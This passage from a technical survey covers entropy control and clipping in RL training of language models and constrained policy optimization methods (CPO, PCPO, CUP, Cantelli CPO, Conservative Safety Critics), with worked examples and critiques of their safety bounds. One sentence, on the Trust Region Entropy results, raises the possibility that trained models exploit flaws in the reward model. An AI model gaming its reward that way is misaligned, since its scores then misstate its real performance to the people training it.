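Whether a higher clip helps depends on the model. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, tested upper clip ranges from 0.20 to 0.32 on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. For models that had only been pretrained, a higher clip barely changed entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. Only about 0.3% of their tokens reached the clip. For models that had been trained further, a higher clip slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. The smaller model did best at 0.32 and the larger one at 0.28.

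In the same work, the words that reached the clip at 0.20 were mostly connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. At 0.28, they were mostly common words such as "is" and "the".

Qi and colleagues removed the clip only for tokens with a probability below 10%. Removing only the upper side kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower side made learning much faster at first, but then entropy collapsed and performance fell. Removing both sides worked best. Quickly discouraging bad rare tokens seems to speed up learning, and encouraging good ones seems to help keep the gains.

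Raising the clip may also only delay entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical training failures, reports that Clip-Higher delayed the loss of entropy long enough to seem to have solved the problem, but failed when used alone. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that it helped preserve entropy in prolonged training, but used it together with other measures. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that even with the raised clip, the update still often excluded tokens at the most uncertain points in a text.

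A fixed clip is a particular problem for hard questions. If only one of 16 answers is correct, GRPO's usual scaling gives it an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 if half the answers are correct. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the larger advantage pushes harder on the answer's tokens, so they reach the clip sooner. It therefore sets the clip range according to how many answers in the group were correct. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) instead widens the upper range for unlikely tokens and narrows it for likely ones, much as TRGPPO did in 2019. With this change, entropy rises steadily during training.

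Higher entropy does not always make exploration more useful. *POPE* (2026) found that on hard problems, a higher clip limit raised entropy without teaching the model the rare successful answer. A few gradient steps were not enough for the model to learn the whole answer. They mainly raised the probability of words such as "Wait" and "maybe" and made the model less sure of what it would otherwise have written. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) similarly objects to entropy as a measure because it can be the same for many correct strategies as for many different wrong answers.

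*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that accuracy did not follow entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of a standard set of maths problems, against 77% for DAPO. With another method, Clip-Cov, accuracy fell from 61% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Nearly every answer was then wrong, so most updates contained no signal that could help the model recover, as in the auction experiments.

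### Trust Region Entropy

The traditional way to keep a policy random is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for language models because it spreads probability over the whole vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, of which only a few make sense at any given point. If the bonus moves 0.1% of the probability to nonsensical tokens at every step, a text of 512 tokens has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a text of 8,192 tokens has a 0.03% chance.

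Their experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, fit this explanation. A very small bonus helped when answers were limited to 32 tokens, but not when the limit was 512. With the 512-token limit, a bonus a hundred times larger cut accuracy from 64.1% to essentially zero.

Their method, Trust Region Entropy, rewards randomness only among plausible tokens. At each step, it selects a set of likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and adds a bonus for the entropy of the result. TRE-K uses the two most likely tokens. TRE-P uses the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 99%, so when one token reaches that threshold alone, the bonus is zero. "Trust region" here means the set of tokens, while PPO's usual clip still limits the size of the update.

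Huang and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on competition maths, Countdown and a preference task in which a learned reward model scores the answers. Each task had 7,500 training examples and 5,000 test examples. Besides PPO and the ordinary entropy bonus, they tested Forking-Tokens, which updates only the most uncertain fifth of positions, and KL-Cov, which adds a KL penalty at the positions that contribute most to the loss of entropy. Maths and Countdown scores are percentages:

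| Method | Maths, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | Preference, 1.5B | Maths, 7B | Countdown, 7B | Preference, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.04 | 64.12 | 3.24 | 73.52 | 72.38 | 2.88 |
| Entropy bonus | 56.64 | 63.20 | 3.19 | 73.66 | 72.60 | 2.87 |
| Forking-Tokens | 57.16 | 62.82 | 3.32 | 73.59 | 72.94 | 2.85 |
| KL-Cov | 58.23 | 66.50 | 3.39 | 73.79 | 73.40 | 2.95 |
| TRE-K | 58.26 | 66.28 | 3.82 | 74.29 | 74.76 | 2.97 |
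| TRE-P | 58.28 | 66.96 | 3.88 | 74.27 | 75.30 | 3.03 |

TRE-P beat PPO on every task, by up to 2.9 percentage points on Countdown. Its lead over KL-Cov in maths is only 0.05 points for the smaller model, and the table doesn't show variation across training runs. The preference scores come from the same kind of reward model that guided training, so they may partly reflect answers that exploit its flaws, a possibility Huang and colleagues don't address.

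The method kept the policies more random. In maths and Countdown, the average probability of PPO's most likely token rose to about 99%, against 90% to 92% with TRE-P. TRE-K was less stable. Its figure dropped to about 67% halfway through training on Countdown, perhaps because it rewards a second option even when only one token makes sense. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9%, which includes more tokens, lowered the smaller model's Countdown score from 66.96% to 65.7%.

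### Brake or protection

Clip-Higher and TRGPPO let the probabilities of rare actions increase more, whereas Trust Region Entropy excludes the rarest actions from its bonus. These methods rest on different assumptions about whether rare actions are useful. Clip-Higher acts only on tokens that have already appeared in a successful answer, so there is some evidence that they help. An entropy bonus raises the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they have ever helped, and most of the unlikely tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 are never useful.

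The evidence that the limit hinders discovery comes mainly from PPO's clip, which restricts rare actions much more than a KL limit does. The 2019 bandit experiments and the tests without an upper clip show that a ratio is a poor way to limit rare actions, but they don't show that trust regions in general prevent discovery. In the running example, removing the limit altogether ended exploration after one update. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, language models trained without a trust region collapsed, which also prevents discovery.

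The limit on each update slows discovery, but it also limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose a batch visits a state 1,000 times, and noise makes a harmful action look good. The old policy chose that action 1% of the time, so it tried it about 10 times. After one update, the next 1,000 visits include about 15 tries with δ = 0.001, 31 with δ = 0.01 and up to 1,000 with no limit. If the action is actually the best one available, the agent takes it up at the same slow rate.

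The better step size therefore depends on how many of the promising rare actions are good and on how much harm a failed trial does. A wrong answer to a maths question wastes only a little computing time, so a language model can fail many times while finding one better method. The robot, however, may break if each of the 21 extra tries at δ = 0.01 ends in a fall.

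## Adding a cost limit: constrained policy optimization

A small trust region slows the policy's changes, but the agent still chooses the direction of each change by predicted return alone. If falling forwards earns reward, TRPO will still move the policy towards falling, but slowly. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, also predicts the cost of each candidate policy and rules out any whose predicted cost exceeds the limit d_C. The step size determines how wrong that cost prediction can be.

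### Predicting the cost of an update

CPO predicts a new policy's cost with the same kind of surrogate as for the return:

L_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) × E[A_C(s, a)], with s drawn from d and a drawn from π′

J_C(π) is the current policy's cost, which the agent estimates from its latest batch. The CPO update is then

maximise L(π′), subject to L_C(π′) ≤ d_C and E[KL(π′‖π)] ≤ δ

The agent therefore chooses from the overlap between the trust region and the set of policies with an acceptable predicted cost.

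Achiam and colleagues start from a stricter update. It lowers the predicted return and raises the predicted cost, each by a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. These penalties are large enough to cover the worst possible prediction error. If the first policy meets the cost limit and the agent knows the advantages exactly, every later policy also meets the limit and the return never falls. The agent always has an allowed choice because it can keep its current policy.

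However, the steps would be tiny. For example, if a policy's cost is 5 below the limit, γ = 0.99 and ε_C (ε computed for costs) is 0.1, an update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged could have a KL divergence of at most 0.000013. CPO drops both penalties and uses a fixed δ instead, as TRPO does.

### Solving for one update

Let x be the change in the policy's parameters. As in TRPO, g is the gradient of the return surrogate and H is the Fisher matrix. CPO adds b, the gradient of the cost surrogate, and u = J_C(π) − d_C, the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. If the policy is within the limit, u is negative. For small changes, the agent can solve a simpler problem with two linear formulas and a quadratic one:

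maximise gᵀx, subject to u + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

When the trust region and the cost limit overlap, the solution has the form

x = (1/λ) H⁻¹(g − νb)

The number λ sets the length of the step. The number ν is how much predicted return the agent gives up to lower the predicted cost by one unit. If TRPO's step already satisfies the limit, ν is zero and CPO takes the same step. Achiam and colleagues give explicit formulas for λ and ν for a single cost limit. With several limits, the agent finds a separate ν for each by solving a small optimisation problem.

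Suppose the robot's policy has two parameters, one that lengthens its stride and one that lowers its crouch, in units that make H the identity matrix. With δ = 0.01, the trust region is a circle of radius √(2δ), or 0.141. Each unit of stride adds 10 to the predicted return and 3 to the predicted cost. Each unit of crouch takes 4 off the predicted cost and doesn't affect the return. The update depends on the current cost:

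| Current cost | Change in stride | Change in crouch | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in cost | Price of cost, ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | +0.141 | 0 | +1.41 | +0.42 | 0 |
| At the limit | +0.113 | +0.085 | +1.13 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 above the limit | +0.020 | +0.140 | +0.20 | −0.50 | 2.8 |
| 1 above the limit | −0.085 | +0.113 | −0.85 | −0.71 | recovery step |

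When its cost is at the limit, the robot keeps 80% of TRPO's predicted gain by crouching lower as it lengthens its stride. When its cost is 0.5 above the limit, most of the step goes toward reducing it.

In the last row, no policy in the trust region has an acceptable predicted cost, because one step can lower the cost by at most 0.71. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and lowers the predicted cost as fast as possible:

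x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) × H⁻¹b

The robot shortens its stride, and the next update can bring it back to the limit. As before, smaller steps would keep an unsafe policy unsafe for longer. With δ = 0.0001, each update could lower the cost by only 0.071, so returning to the limit would take 15 updates instead of two.

After either kind of step, CPO runs TRPO's line search with an added check on the predicted cost. The line search cannot correct the cost surrogate, which is still based on the states that the old policy visited.

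### What the guarantee is worth

For exact surrogates and exact solutions of the update, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

J_C(π′) ≤ d_C + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²

The proof applies the average-divergence bound to costs and uses Pinsker's inequality to limit the mean total variation to √(δ/2). Any excess over the cost limit doesn't build up from one update to the next, because each update starts from the current policy's actual cost. The bound doesn't cover recovery steps, which are taken when no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the limit.

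With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the expected discounted cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400ε_C. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information unless ε_C is below about 0.07. With ε_C = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 1 with the same ε_C would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A step that small would raise the robot's long-stride probability from 0.2 to only 0.2004, and changing the policy by a given amount would take about 140 times as many updates as with δ = 0.01.

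This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because ε_C also shrinks with the step if the policy changes smoothly. The difference is large:

| δ | Possible excess if ε_C stays at 0.1 | Possible excess if ε_C shrinks in proportion to √δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 0.000001 | 1.4 | 0.014 |

The agent can't tell which column applies, because ε_C is a maximum over all states, including those it has never visited. The bound therefore helps the user decide which way to adjust the step size, but it doesn't give a usable ceiling on cost. A smaller δ tightens control of the cost, and a longer horizon calls for a smaller δ. The user has to find out by experiment how much cost a particular δ produces.

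The bound also assumes that the agent has the exact value of J_C(π). If the robot falls in 5% of its trials, a batch of 100 trials will usually show a rate between 1% and 9%. If the agent happens to measure 1%, the constraint will allow a riskier gait than it should. A smaller δ limits how far one update can move the policy based on that estimate, but only more trials make the estimate more accurate.

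Achiam and colleagues therefore add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. At each step, they use the actual cost plus a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed time. The agent then limits this sum, which is never less than the actual cost. The extra term also gives the agent a warning before it reaches an unsafe state.

### The 2017 experiments

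Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earned reward for running around a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. There were no walls, so only the cost kept it inside. In Gather, the agent collected green apples and had to avoid red bombs. They trained a simple point-shaped agent and a four-legged robot on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limits, so reward and safety did conflict in these tasks.

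The main comparison was with primal-dual optimisation, which subtracts ν times the cost from the reward and adjusts ν after each batch:

new ν = max(0, ν + learning rate × (J_C(π) − d_C))

CPO calculates the penalty weight it needs at every update, whereas this method learns it gradually. For example, if the cost stays 0.5 above the limit and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight takes 24 updates to rise from 0 to 1.2. Achiam and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of trust region to make the comparison fair.

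CPO kept the cost close to the limit on every task, and almost exactly at it for the point agent. Primal-dual optimisation usually ended with an acceptable policy but exceeded the limit during training. For example, the four-legged robot on the Circle task roughly met the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, when its cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty weight of 1,000 kept the point agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its return.

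A fixed penalty was also hard to set. On the same four-legged task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

Most of these results concern the shaped cost, which the algorithm was limiting. In a separate test of the true cost, shaping almost completely made up for CPO's errors, and CPO came close to the limit even without shaping. The experiments used at most ten runs per setting on two kinds of task, so they showed that CPO could work but not how often it would.

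### Missed limits in Safety Gym

CPO did much worse on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for measuring safety during training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) tested it in 18 of these environments. Three robots, including a four-legged one, had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, and the layout changed in every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact added 1 to the cost, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

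The researchers compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, which learn how heavily to penalise cost, much as primal-dual optimisation does. The table gives averages relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. "Excess" is how far the final policy's cost exceeded the limit, and "cost in training" is the average cost per step over the whole run.

| Method | Return | Excess | Cost in training |
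|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a learned price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a learned price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO removed less than half of PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. For the four-legged robot, CPO's excess was slightly larger than PPO's, though smaller than TRPO's. The Lagrangian methods kept that robot close to the limit, but its return was at most about 5% of PPO's, so it stayed safe largely by not doing the task.

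Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and conclude that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more specific explanation. In these runs, the predicted cost stayed within the limit while the true cost exceeded it, so the surrogate probably caused the failures, not the method of solving the update.

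CPO and Lagrangian methods also respond differently to a persistent prediction error. Suppose the true cost after every update is 5 higher than predicted. CPO aims for a predicted cost equal to the limit of 25 each time, so the true cost stays at 30. A Lagrangian method keeps increasing its penalty on cost while the measured cost is above 25, so a constant error can't keep the cost above the limit. This could explain part of the gap, but the experiments don't test its effect separately.

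The test was also somewhat unfavourable to CPO because the researchers left out cost shaping, which had compensated for most of CPO's errors in 2017. They ran each method only three times per environment, chose the settings by hand and warned that better settings may exist. But CPO failed to meet the limit in nearly every environment, so bad luck in a few runs is unlikely to be the cause.

Lagrangian methods can make the cost oscillate around its limit. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, responds to accumulated past excess, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then it is often too high. On one task with a limit of 200, the four-legged robot's cost swung above and below the limit throughout training. Achiam damped these swings by also basing the multiplier on the current excess and how fast it is changing. He notes that a method that oscillates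 around the limit is unsuitable if a single violation would be catastrophic, even if it eventually settles.

None of these methods can avoid unsafe events altogether. Ray and colleagues point out that an agent with neither past data nor a model of its environment has to keep experiencing such events to learn about them.

### Projecting the policy back to the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the case where the current policy already exceeds the cost limit. Its method, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. It needs no separate recovery rule or line search.

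In the two-parameter example, a robot at the cost limit first lengthens its stride by 0.141. The projection then changes the update to +0.091 in stride and +0.068 in crouch. The predicted gain is 0.91, compared with 1.13 for CPO, because the projection shortens the step.

If the robot's cost starts 1 above the limit, PCPO brings the predicted cost back to the limit in one update, which CPO cannot do. The predicted return falls by 0.29, compared with 0.85 for CPO's recovery step. But the update's KL divergence is 0.026, well above the trust region's bound of 0.01.

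The theory accounts for this larger move. If the current policy meets the limit, PCPO has the same bound as CPO. If it exceeds the limit by u, the bound has the same form with a larger number in place of δ:

δ + u² / (2bᵀH⁻¹b)

In the example this is 0.03, so the possible excess with γ = 0.99 rises from about 1,400ε_C to 2,400ε_C. The further the policy's cost is above the limit, the further the projection moves the policy and the less reliable the cost prediction becomes. PCPO therefore recovers faster by loosening some of the trust region's control.

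Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues tested PCPO on two tasks from the CPO experiments and two traffic-control tasks. On average, it had about 3.5 times less constraint violation and 15% more reward than earlier methods. But its projection uses the same cost surrogate as CPO, so PCPO still has the error that Achiam blames for the Safety Gym failures.

### CUP and its tighter bound

*CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) also improves the policy first and then projects it back. In the second stage, it adds to the predicted cost a penalty proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so an update that moves further from the old policy must leave a larger margin below the limit. This penalty resembles the one in the strict update that Achiam and colleagues abandoned, but the user can choose a smaller coefficient. CUP also uses ordinary gradient steps, which avoid computing with the Fisher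 matrix.

The February 2022 version of the paper claims a bound tighter than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the maximum possible excess over the cost limit would fall from about 1,400ε_C to 14ε_C.

The one-way trap described earlier contradicts this claim. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the surrogate predicts a gain of 1, but the actual gain is 0.053. This error of 0.947 exceeds the claimed bound of 0.18 but is within CPO's bound of 1.8. The extra factor of the horizon is necessary when mistakes are permanent, so no proof can remove it for all problems.

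The experimental results don't depend on the bound. Yang, Ji and colleagues trained each method ten times on five simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average cost and return after 500 updates:

| Task | Cost limit | CPO cost | CUP cost | CPO return | CUP return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.1 | 120.8 | 99.1 | 1,030 | 1,744 |
| Hopper | 82.8 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 876 | 2,026 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 18.8 | 33.4 |
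| Humanoid | 20.1 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 327 | 1,067 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50.0 | 43.6 | 48.2 | 238 | 769 |

CPO exceeded the limit on three of the five tasks, which supports the Safety Gym finding. CUP's average stayed just below the limit on all five, with a higher return each time. Since the claimed bound is wrong, the improvement must come from something else, perhaps the added penalty or the different way of optimising. The table describes only the policies at the end of training, not those the agent ran while learning.

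### Average cost and rare bad episodes

A more basic objection is that a limit on average cost allows rare disasters. Suppose the limit is an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode meets this limit, and so does one with no cost in 39 of 40 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the other. If an episode with a cost of 1,000 destroys the robot, only the first policy is acceptable. Ray and colleagues note that a constraint can instead limit the probability of a costly episode or the average cost of the worst episodes.

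Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold ℓ. The simplest approach, assigning a cost of 1 to every episode above the threshold and 0 to the rest and then using ordinary CPO, gives very noisy estimates when few episodes are above it. If only 2% are, a batch of 100 contains about two from which the agent can learn what to avoid. The estimates get noisier as the permitted probability falls.

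Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the probability of a high value using only the mean and the standard deviation. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of an episode's total cost, and let p be the permitted probability. The constraint is satisfied if μ is at most ℓ and

(1/p − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)²

For p = 0.02, the left side is 49σ², so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. If the threshold is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the average cost can be at most 30. If the costs followed a normal distribution, a margin of about two standard deviations would be enough, but Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

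CPO can only handle costs that add up step by step, and the variance doesn't. The method therefore tracks the accumulated cost y and, when there is no discounting, counts each new cost c as c² + 2yc. These terms add up to the square of the total cost, which gives the variance once the agent knows the mean. For example, a cost of 3 after an accumulated cost of 10 adds 9 + 60 = 69, which is 13² − 10². The same cost therefore counts for more when the episode has already accumulated a higher cost.

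The theory again gives bounds proportional to √(2δ)γ/(1−γ)², where γ is now the discount factor for costs. The bound on the mean is the same as CPO's. The bound on the Cantelli condition also contains terms of order 1/p, so it becomes looser as the permitted probability p falls. The experiments use γ = 1 for costs, which makes these bounds infinite, so the only evidence for the method's safety is the experimental results.

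Those experiments set p to 2% and ran each method 30 times. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run without using too much energy. In PointGoal, the agent moves towards targets among hazards, and in IcyLake, it crosses a small grid with icy tiles. CPO used the simple cost of 0 or 1 per episode. The table covers the second half of training. "Safe runs" are those in which, on average, at most 2% of episodes exceeded the threshold.

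| Task | Costly episodes, CPO | Costly episodes, Cantelli | Safe runs, CPO | Safe runs, Cantelli | Reward, CPO | Reward, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 100% | 203 | 81 |
| PointGoal | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0% | 87% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

The Cantelli method was safe far more often than CPO, but it earned 30% to 67% less reward. A version of CPO that limits the average cost of the worst episodes did as well as the Cantelli method on PointGoal, with 87% safe runs and a reward of 6.4. It was safe in only 53% of runs on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt.

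Assuming so little about the distribution accounts for some of the lost reward, but assuming a normal distribution would have been dangerous. On EcoAnt, that assumption would have underestimated the final probability of a high-cost episode by a factor of about two million.

The method works best when most episodes have some cost, because the whole batch then contributes to the estimates of the mean and variance. It is less useful for a robot whose trial ends at its first fall, because an ordinary cost limit already caps the probability of a fall.

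## Adding a pessimistic predictor of failure

CPO exceeds its limits when it underestimates cost. A smaller δ reduces the part of that error caused by the shift in states. Another remedy is to raise the prediction on purpose, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do in Conservative Safety Critics (CSC). CSC combines a KL limit on each update with a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the probability of failure after an action in a given state. The critic overestimates this probability, and the agent uses it both when acting and when updating its policy.

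The agent's only information about danger is a cost of 1 when it fails, and failure ends the episode. The cost limit χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure in an episode.

### How the critic becomes pessimistic

An ordinary safety critic, Q_C(s, a), learns to match a target that is 1 after a failure and otherwise γ times the predicted risk at the next step. CSC adds a term that raises the predictions for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the agent's records. The term comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets, where it has the opposite sign and keeps predicted rewards low.

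Let κ be the weight of this term, and let π_data(a|s) be how often action a appears in the records for state s. The prediction that minimises the training error is then

Q_C(s, a) = target + κ[π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1]

Suppose the robot's records contain 20% long strides and its current policy takes 30%. With κ = 0.5, the predicted risk of a long stride rises by 0.25 and the predicted risk of a short step falls by about 0.06. Averaged over the current policy's actions, the prediction is about 0.03 too high. The critic is pessimistic on average, but mainly about actions that the policy takes more often than before. If the policy hasn't changed since the agent collected its records, the added term has no effect.

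### Resampling and updating

At each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if the predicted risk is no higher than a cutoff:

cutoff = (1−γ) × (χ − failure rate in the last batch)

Otherwise it draws again. The implementation stops after 100 draws and takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, even if that risk is above the cutoff.

The cutoff is very strict. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, it is 0.0003 after a batch without failures, and negative after a batch in which more than 3% of episodes failed. For a policy that fails in 3% of episodes, the average risk at the start of an episode is about 100 times the highest possible cutoff, if later failures count in full. The agent will therefore often take the safest of 100 sampled actions. An action that the policy takes only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being in that sample, so the agent may take it far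 more often than its policy would.

The policy update resembles CPO's but uses the pessimistic cost advantages. CSC adjusts its penalty weight gradually, as the Lagrangian methods do, and enforces the KL limit with TRPO's line search. If 20 attempts fail, the agent keeps its old policy.

### The bound on failures

Theorem 1 of the paper adds two terms to CPO's bound. With high probability, the new policy satisfies

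J_C(π′) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²

CPO's bound leaves out the sampling error, ζ, which is the gap between the old policy's measured failure rate and its true one. The paper treats ζ as inversely proportional to the number of samples. The error of an average normally shrinks more slowly, with the square root of that number, and the paper's own proof of a later theorem uses this slower rate.

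Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the new policy's expected cost advantage. The update must keep the overestimated cost within χ, so the cost predicted without the overestimate must be lower. Δ is divided by 1−γ because the overestimate applies at every step of the effective horizon. The last term is CPO's allowance for the change in which states the policy visits.

The theorem bounds discounted cost, although Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe J_C as the probability of failure. Their episodes last 500 steps, and with γ = 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts only about 5% as much as a fall at the start. A policy could therefore meet the bound and still fail often late in its episodes.

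### Trading pessimism for step size

The overestimate lowers the bound and a larger step raises it, so in principle more pessimism could pay for larger steps. To bring the bound down to χ, the overestimate has to cancel the other two terms. The paper limits ε_C to 2, because the critic's predictions cannot exceed 1, and obtains the condition

Δ > 2√(2δ)γ/(1−γ) + (1−γ)ζ

Cutting δ by a factor of 100 reduces the overestimate needed for the step itself to a tenth. However, under the paper's formulas, its experiments could not have met the condition. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which requires an overestimate of 28 even with no sampling error. If predictions lie between 0 and 1, an advantage lies between −1 and 1, so the overestimate cannot exceed 2. Meeting the condition would therefore require δ to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 200 times smaller than the value they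 used. The true ε_C cannot exceed 1 for a probability of failure, which halves the required overestimate to 14, still far above the maximum of 2.

Even an overestimate of 2 would be too large to use. The update must find a policy whose overestimated cost is within the limit, so Δ can be only slightly larger than the new policy's real reduction in risk. Suppose the old policy's risk averages 3% over the states it visits. No new policy can reduce that by more than three percentage points, so Δ cannot be much above 0.03. With ε_C at 2, the condition would then require a δ of about 10⁻⁸.

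The way CSC produces its pessimism causes a further difficulty. For small policy changes, the average overestimate is about 2κ times the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that produced the records. If the records come from the previous policy, and the last update used its full allowance in every state, the overestimate is about 2κδ. It shrinks faster than the √δ that the condition requires, so smaller steps need a larger κ:

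| δ | Overestimate needed | κ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28 | 1,400 |
| 0.0001 | 2.8 | 14,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.28 | 140,000 |

The researchers set κ to 0.5. Records from much older policies would produce a larger overestimate, but hardly enough to close a gap of this size. The researchers warn that too much pessimism would stop the agent, because it would keep drawing actions without finding an acceptable one. The cap of 100 draws prevents this, but they acknowledge that it breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

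Theorem 3 depends on the same condition. According to the theorem, if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as much data would bring ten times as many failures. The proof drops the overestimate and the step-size term on the assumption that the overestimate is larger. If it isn't, a fixed δ adds the same allowance at every update, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of updates. Shrinking δ in proportion to 1/t would restore the square-root rate without any pessimism, but the agent would learn more and more slowly.

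A separate theorem limits how much the constraint slows learning. The extra loss after many updates is at most the average penalty weight, divided by the learning rate and multiplied by

(1−χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1−γ)²

With the paper's settings, the second part is about 5,600, so changing χ hardly affects the bound. The loss disappears only if the average penalty weight tends to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the weight falls during training, but if the most rewarding policies are too risky, the weight must stay positive to keep the agent away from them.

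### The gap in Lemma 1

Theorem 1 assumes that the new policy's predicted cost is within χ. Lemma 1 is meant to prove this from the resampling rule. Every executed action has a predicted risk below the cutoff, so according to the proof, the new policy's expected cost advantage must be below it too.

But the executed actions are the old policy's actions after the critic has removed the risky ones, so they are not samples from either the new policy or the old one. Suppose the critic rates a long stride at a 2% risk and a short step at 0.01%, and the cutoff is 0.03%. The robot executes only short steps, so every executed action passes. If the update now raises the long-stride probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the new policy's expected cost advantage is 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.0001), or about 0.2%, which is more than six times the lemma's claimed ceiling.

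The theorem also doesn't cover the policy and filter combined, which is what the agent always runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes between treating a filter as part of the environment and treating it as part of the policy. The bound assumes fixed transition probabilities, but if the filter is part of the environment, CSC changes them whenever it retrains the critic. If the filter is part of the policy, the KL limit has to apply to the filtered actions, and CSC applies it to the unfiltered ones. Retraining can raise an action's predicted risk just above the cutoff, and the agent may then stop taking that action at once, however small δ is.

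Theorem 1 still holds if the policy update itself keeps the predicted cost within χ. A gradually adjusted penalty weight does not ensure this at every update, so the theorem describes an idealised version of CSC.

### The 2020 experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated robot tasks. In two of them, a point-shaped agent and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, and spending 25 steps in traps counted as a failure. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block across a table, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot, the Laikago, had to walk as fast as possible without falling. Because walking is hard to learn, every method on that task began with a controller that could already stand.

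The experiments compared CSC with CPO, TRPO, and a version of TRPO that subtracted 10 from the reward for each failure. A fourth baseline estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among 20 critics. All results are averages over four runs, and the main comparison used χ = 0.03.

CSC failed up to 50% less often than the earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO and the 20-critic method also came close to zero failures eventually, but CSC got there much earlier in training, which matters more for safe exploration than the final rate. In the car task, giving the agent 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states before training reduced failures further.

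As expected, runs with a stricter limit χ had fewer failures but learned more slowly. Even runs with χ = 0 had quite a few failures at first, because the critic had not yet learned to predict failure. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

The paper reports no runs with a different δ, so it doesn't test whether pessimism can replace small steps. Performance was nearly the same with the pessimism weight κ set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so the benefit may come mostly from having a critic and choosing the safest of many draws, rather than from the overestimate. A run with the same filter and an ordinary critic would have settled this, but the comparison does not include one.

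### Later tests of pessimistic critics

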